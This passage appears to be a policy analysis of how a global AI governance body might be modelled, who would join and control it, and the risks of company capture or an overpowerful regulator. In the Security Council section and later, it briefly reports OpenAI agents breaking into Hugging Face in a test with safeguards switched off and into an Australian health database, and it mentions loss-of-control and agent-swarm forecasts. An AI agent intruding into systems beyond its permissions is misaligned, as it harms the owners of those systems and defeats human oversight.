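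Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, propose that charitable foundations fund a prototype institution to coordinate regulators, gather experts and publish good practices while states negotiate a permanent one. They estimate that private US foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy.

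Such a body could open quickly, but governments would have no obligations to it. Its independence would also need protection, because a funder could own part of a company whose regulation the body was helping to design. Omidyar Network, where Deb works, is one of the philanthropic organisations that bought shares in Anthropic in 2024.

### Matching the models to the powers

The bodies hold very different powers on the scale from assessing science to forbidding a model, but none can by itself order a private company to withdraw a product.

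| Model | Power it could supply for AI | How it works | Main weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assessing the science | Experts review research and governments approve the summary | Slow, and companies hold much of the evidence |
| CERN | Joint research, which is not a regulatory power | States share the cost of a laboratory | Rivals won't share valuable or dangerous models |
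| International Energy Agency | Hosting talks and coordinating in an emergency | States with the same problem prepare together | AI producers and users have different interests |
| Mehta and Roy's institute | Assessing risks and proposing standards | Shared research feeds into existing bodies | Nobody has to adopt its work |
| Basel Committee | Setting standards | Supervisors agree on rules and apply them at home | Few countries have an AI supervisor |
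| ICAO | Certifying states | Audits, after which other states may restrict airlines | Software is hard to stop at a border |
| FATF | Certifying states, with punishment by banks and markets | Public lists that scare off banks and investors | Much of its force comes from the dollar |
| Minimum tax | Punishing by taxing what another state leaves untaxed | Other states collect the missing amount | Benefit has no agreed rate, and American groups have an exemption |
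| OPCW | Inspecting | Routine visits, plus inspections on demand | An operator could delete evidence before inspectors got in |

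## Which states would join, and who would control the body

Whichever model governments copied, they would have to agree on who joins the new body and whose votes count. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The speakers wanted different things, as a Security Council meeting that week showed.

### The Security Council meeting

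France used its turn in the Security Council's rotating presidency to call a ministerial meeting on AI for 23 September. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026), the Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI spreads dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. The UN's scientific panel had just described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

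Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common tests and narrow agreements. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which only a few companies and countries have it (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). He recommended open-source models, which are his company's business.

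The ministers disagreed more than the executives did. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any international dialogue to be based on consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The United States opposed a global regulator outright. Either Russia or the United States could veto a binding resolution, so the Security Council is unlikely to create a regulator.

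### Why the United States refuses

President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also quotes him as saying that America leads China "by a lot" and will keep it that way. His administration wants the industry to police itself.

The best American arguments concern who would control a global body and whether governments understand AI well enough to regulate it. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, said her government would not cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*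 (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that governments should build their own expertise first, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

If a global regulator decided by majority, governments with no frontier developers, some of them hostile to the United States, could halt American projects. Its inspectors might also take secrets back to their own countries. These are serious objections to a regulator, but they hardly apply to a panel that reviews published research and cannot give orders, which the United States also voted against.

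Self-policing is also a problem because two of the companies concerned have asked for outside rules. Jack Clark of Anthropic compared the present arrangement to letting a race car loose on the streets at night without brakes (AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026)).

The administration is more willing to talk to China directly. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They did not say what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it (An Ninh Thủ Đô, *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before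 release (Sputnik 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

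A channel between Washington and Beijing avoids most of the American objections, since no third country gets a vote and no inspector enters a data centre. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But neither government has promised to stop anything, and other countries have to rely on what the two choose to tell them.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Some want far stricter rules than the administration would accept. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

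Congress cannot make a president join an international body. A treaty needs the president's agreement as well as two-thirds of the senators voting, and overriding a veto of an ordinary bill takes a two-thirds vote in each house. But Congress controls spending and can attach conditions to bills the president wants.

Under Robert Trager's plan, an AI standards body would certify countries partly on the basis of their laws. If Congress required testing and incident reports, the United States would meet part of the standard without joining, which would make it easier for a later president to sign up.

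### China's case for the UN

China argues that AI rules should come from the UN, where every state has a seat. In September 2025 its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the UN's new panel and Global Dialogue a significant step forward (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). At the Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological supremacy through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

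The accusation has some merit. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China while rejecting the only forum where China and other countries could object. China already regulates algorithms and training data and requires companies to label AI-generated content, so common rules might disrupt Chinese companies less than American ones.

But the Chinese government also wants AI under control for security reasons. In an article on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for tighter supervision to protect political stability and defend against cyberattacks and disinformation by "hostile forces". Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI* reports that he named an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as examples of new threats. Meanwhile, a foreign ministry spokesman complained that Western "threat narratives" make cooperation harder.

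A chatbot that helps someone criticise the Communist Party might therefore be a security risk in Beijing and an ordinary product in Paris. A global body could avoid that dispute by covering only dangers such as biological weapons and leaving each country to decide what an AI may say, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023.

China has also founded its own organisation, the Shanghai-based WAICO, which puts no duties on AI companies. The Russian analyst Sytnik asks whether China can keep speaking for poorer countries when it is one of the two leading AI powers, or whether the organisation will become a bargaining tool in China's talks with the United States.

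### Tests for some, access for others

Middle powers are exposed to models they do not control. In Australia, a model built by an American company intruded into the country's health statistics. This exposure is the best reason for Finland, Norway and the other signatories of the September statement to want compulsory testing and outside evaluation before release. Britain did not sign, but its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

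These governments would find it harder to decide what to do about a model that failed. The European Union can order such a model off its market. If a smaller country did so alone, its own companies might lose useful software, with little effect on the developer.

Many developing countries worry more about missing out on the technology. When the General Assembly created the UN's panel and Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" and stressed sovereignty and help to build capacity (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). A country that trains no frontier models gains little from joining a body that only restricts them, so it is reasonable to meet these demands in exchange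 for its membership.

The BRICS leaders took a similar position in their New Delhi declaration of 12 September 2026, reaffirming the UN's central role and calling for developing countries to have a greater say in global decisions (BRICS (2026)). They did not agree on WAICO. According to Sytnik, the declaration welcomes China's annual AI conference in Shanghai but does not mention WAICO, which was founded on the eve of the conference. Sytnik thinks that India, one of the BRICS members outside WAICO, wants to represent the developing world itself but might join if China shows that the other members have real influence.

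### The 79 to 57 vote

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's panel and Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and its supporters included Brazil, India and China, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a report based on the TASS news agency.

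The draft excludes military uses. It opposes a monopoly on AI by a handful of companies and states and asks for wider access for developing countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. Even if it passes, it will be a recommendation, not binding on states or companies.

Russian media relied on Russian diplomats for their reports of the vote, and the diplomats gave only their own explanation for the opposition. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that Western states resisted the passages on sharing technology and wanted to delay important decisions. That may be part of the reason, but America's European and Asian allies had voted for the panel in February, and 140 countries had supported a 2024 Chinese resolution that also asked for wider access. The opponents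 probably objected more to Russia's wording, or to Russia as the author, than to the panel or wider access.

The voting rule could also change the result. If a new AI body gave each state one vote and decided by simple majority, the 79 would win. If it required two-thirds of those voting for or against, as WAICO does when consensus fails, they would need 91 of the 136 votes and would lose. Neither rule gives extra weight to the states where companies train frontier models, and the United States would be unlikely to accept either.

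### The threat to expel members of both camps

The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries belong, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. Membership gives countries access to shared investment opportunities but is not legally binding.

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed a related American statement on AI in June, telling them they cannot belong to Pax Silica and also take part in initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. The draft does not name China, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα διεκδικούν συμμάχους στην κούρσα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). An American official said more bluntly that countries "cannot have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials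 would send it or whether they would change it first.

The United States argues that partners who share export controls and technology standards need to trust one another, and that a country helping China set rival standards is a doubtful partner. China's embassy in Washington replied that such moves would hold back AI worldwide and serve nobody's interests.

Kazakhstan was then the only country known to belong to both groups. It has large reserves of minerals that chip makers need, as IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides* notes, so expelling it would also have a downside for the United States. WAICO's founding agreement does not forbid members from joining other groups. Singapore, which has been invited to join WAICO, already belongs to Pax Silica.

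Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that states are managing their dependencies on others, from minerals to legal norms, and will not simply choose a side. Kazakhstan fits that view, since it also signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement. But if Washington carried out the threat, small countries would have a reason to avoid any AI body the United States disliked, including one under the UN.

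### A body without the United States or China

A body without the United States would lack authority over most of the leading developers. If China stayed out, the body would not cover the makers of the best open-weight models, and American companies would argue that the rules helped their main competitors. If neither joined, the remaining states could still use their markets and their place in the chip supply chain as leverage.

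Suppose, with invented figures, that an American developer earns $40 billion a year, $10 billion of it in countries that belong to the body. If the members demand tests that cost $500 million a year, the developer will pay rather than lose $10 billion. If they forbid it to release its newest model anywhere in the world, and that model brings in half of the $30 billion it earns in other markets, obeying would cost $15 billion, so it would do better to leave the members' markets. Foreign governments could therefore probably obtain testing, incident reports and audits, but not a worldwide halt.

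Even the milder demand requires members to be willing to let their hospitals and banks go without the best models, some of which defend computers against attack. Open-weight models are even harder to exclude, because anybody can download a copy. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American models, so a ban on untested models could also remove useful defences.

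Chip supply gives outsiders more leverage over both countries, since neither could quickly replace the Dutch, German, South Korean and Japanese suppliers on whom Trager's plan relies. If the suppliers stopped selling, though, companies would keep the chips they already had, so the effect would build over years, and smugglers would profit.

Politics may limit this power more than technology does. Japan and South Korea already belong to Pax Silica, which exists partly to coordinate export controls under American leadership. They are unlikely to use the same exports against the United States. Washington could also retaliate, as it threatened over the global minimum tax before it won an exemption for American companies. A coalition of outsiders could therefore put more pressure on China than on the United States, which would confirm China's suspicion that such a body served American interests.

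A smaller body could still do plenty of useful work, such as testing open-weight models, sharing incident reports and preparing standards that the United States and China could adopt later. But it could not promise to prevent a catastrophe that began in either country.

### Whether the leading companies would capture it

The American economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for groups that support the same regulation for different reasons. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it removed their legal competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an Italian newspaper article, applies the phrase to Amodei's call in September to slow AI development, and argues that Anthropic is both the bootlegger and the Baptist.

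Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, with access to training and deployment. Anthropic would accept them voluntarily and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Il Foglio calls this raising rivals' costs, because a burden a company has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. Altman endorsed the evaluators, and leading laboratories were reportedly discussing an informal agreement to stagger their releases. Il Foglio argues that these are the largest companies, that they are American, and that rivalry with China gives them an excuse for a cartel.

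Companies and other groups reported spending $5.3 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, about one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main federal market regulators. The Il Foglio article also argues that this spending would have been a spectacular failure if companies mainly wanted fewer rules.

The main reply is that a self-interested warning can still be true, just as Baptists could be right about drink even though bootleggers profited from the ban. The UN's panel described the attack on Hugging Face, and Bengio, who does not run an AI company, asked for licences. Licences would burden developers more than Anthropic's own draft bill and do more to keep out newcomers, so a company that mainly wanted a cartel would have had good reason to ask for them. Anthropic may also prefer rules it can easily meet.

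Il Foglio's criticism of Amodei's forecast is better supported. Amodei predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could seize much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Il Foglio says he did not explain how he reached that conclusion. The forecast relies on the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal OpenAI test with safeguards deliberately switched off, so the attack is weak evidence about ordinary use.

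The cartel objection is strongest against the staggered releases. Competitors who agree on when to launch products can keep prices high and customers waiting, whatever their motives. A public authority that set the schedule would at least be accountable for it. The evaluators are easier to defend if the companies do not choose or pay them and the rule exempts developers well below the frontier. A company just behind the leaders would still have to bear the cost with less revenue.

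AI companies could also capture a global body without anyone planning it. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models, so the body would hire from the companies and rely on their data. It would depend on them less if its money came from governments instead of company fees, if it limited how much any one donor could give, and if it kept a public register of gifts. WAICO has neither the limit nor the register.

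### A regulator with too much power

A body that could stop any AI project in the world would also decide who may continue. If it halted every frontier developer except one, that company or country would have no competitor. Members might use inspections to slow their rivals, and a government that controlled the body's staff could learn the secrets of every laboratory. Bengio's warning about concentrated power therefore applies to regulators as well as companies.

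Il Foglio doubts that the state is a safe guardian, since states used poison gas in the First World War and dropped the atomic bombs. It cites a dispute from February 2026, when the US Department of War asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it intended neither use, but insisted that elected or appointed officials, not a private company, should set the limits. That principle is sound in a democracy with working courts, but much less reassuring if the authority is an international body that voters cannot remove.

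One check is to give the body a narrow mandate, such as enforcing the ban on AI-designed biological weapons that Amodei suggested to the Council. A body created for that purpose would have no authority to close a company over wages or political speech. Altman suggested to the Council that governments accountable to their people should shape the standards through democratic processes. Taken strictly, that would exclude China, and the body could not do its job without China.

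Another check is to divide the powers among inspectors, a board and the Security Council, as the nuclear system does, though a veto can block action by the Council.

Voting rules can protect minorities without giving five states a veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, some decisions need two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries. An AI body could require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the states without them. With only two leading AI powers, however, a majority of the first group would in practice require both, so each could veto action against itself.

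An accused company or state would also need somewhere to appeal, which WAICO's members lack, and the judges would need scientific advice from people who did not work for the accused's rivals. A slow appeal is tolerable for a training run that lasts months but not for a model that is already attacking hospitals. The body could be empowered to order a pause that would lapse after a few weeks unless a larger majority renewed it. That would limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious order, but a government or company could ignore a short order as easily as a permanent one.
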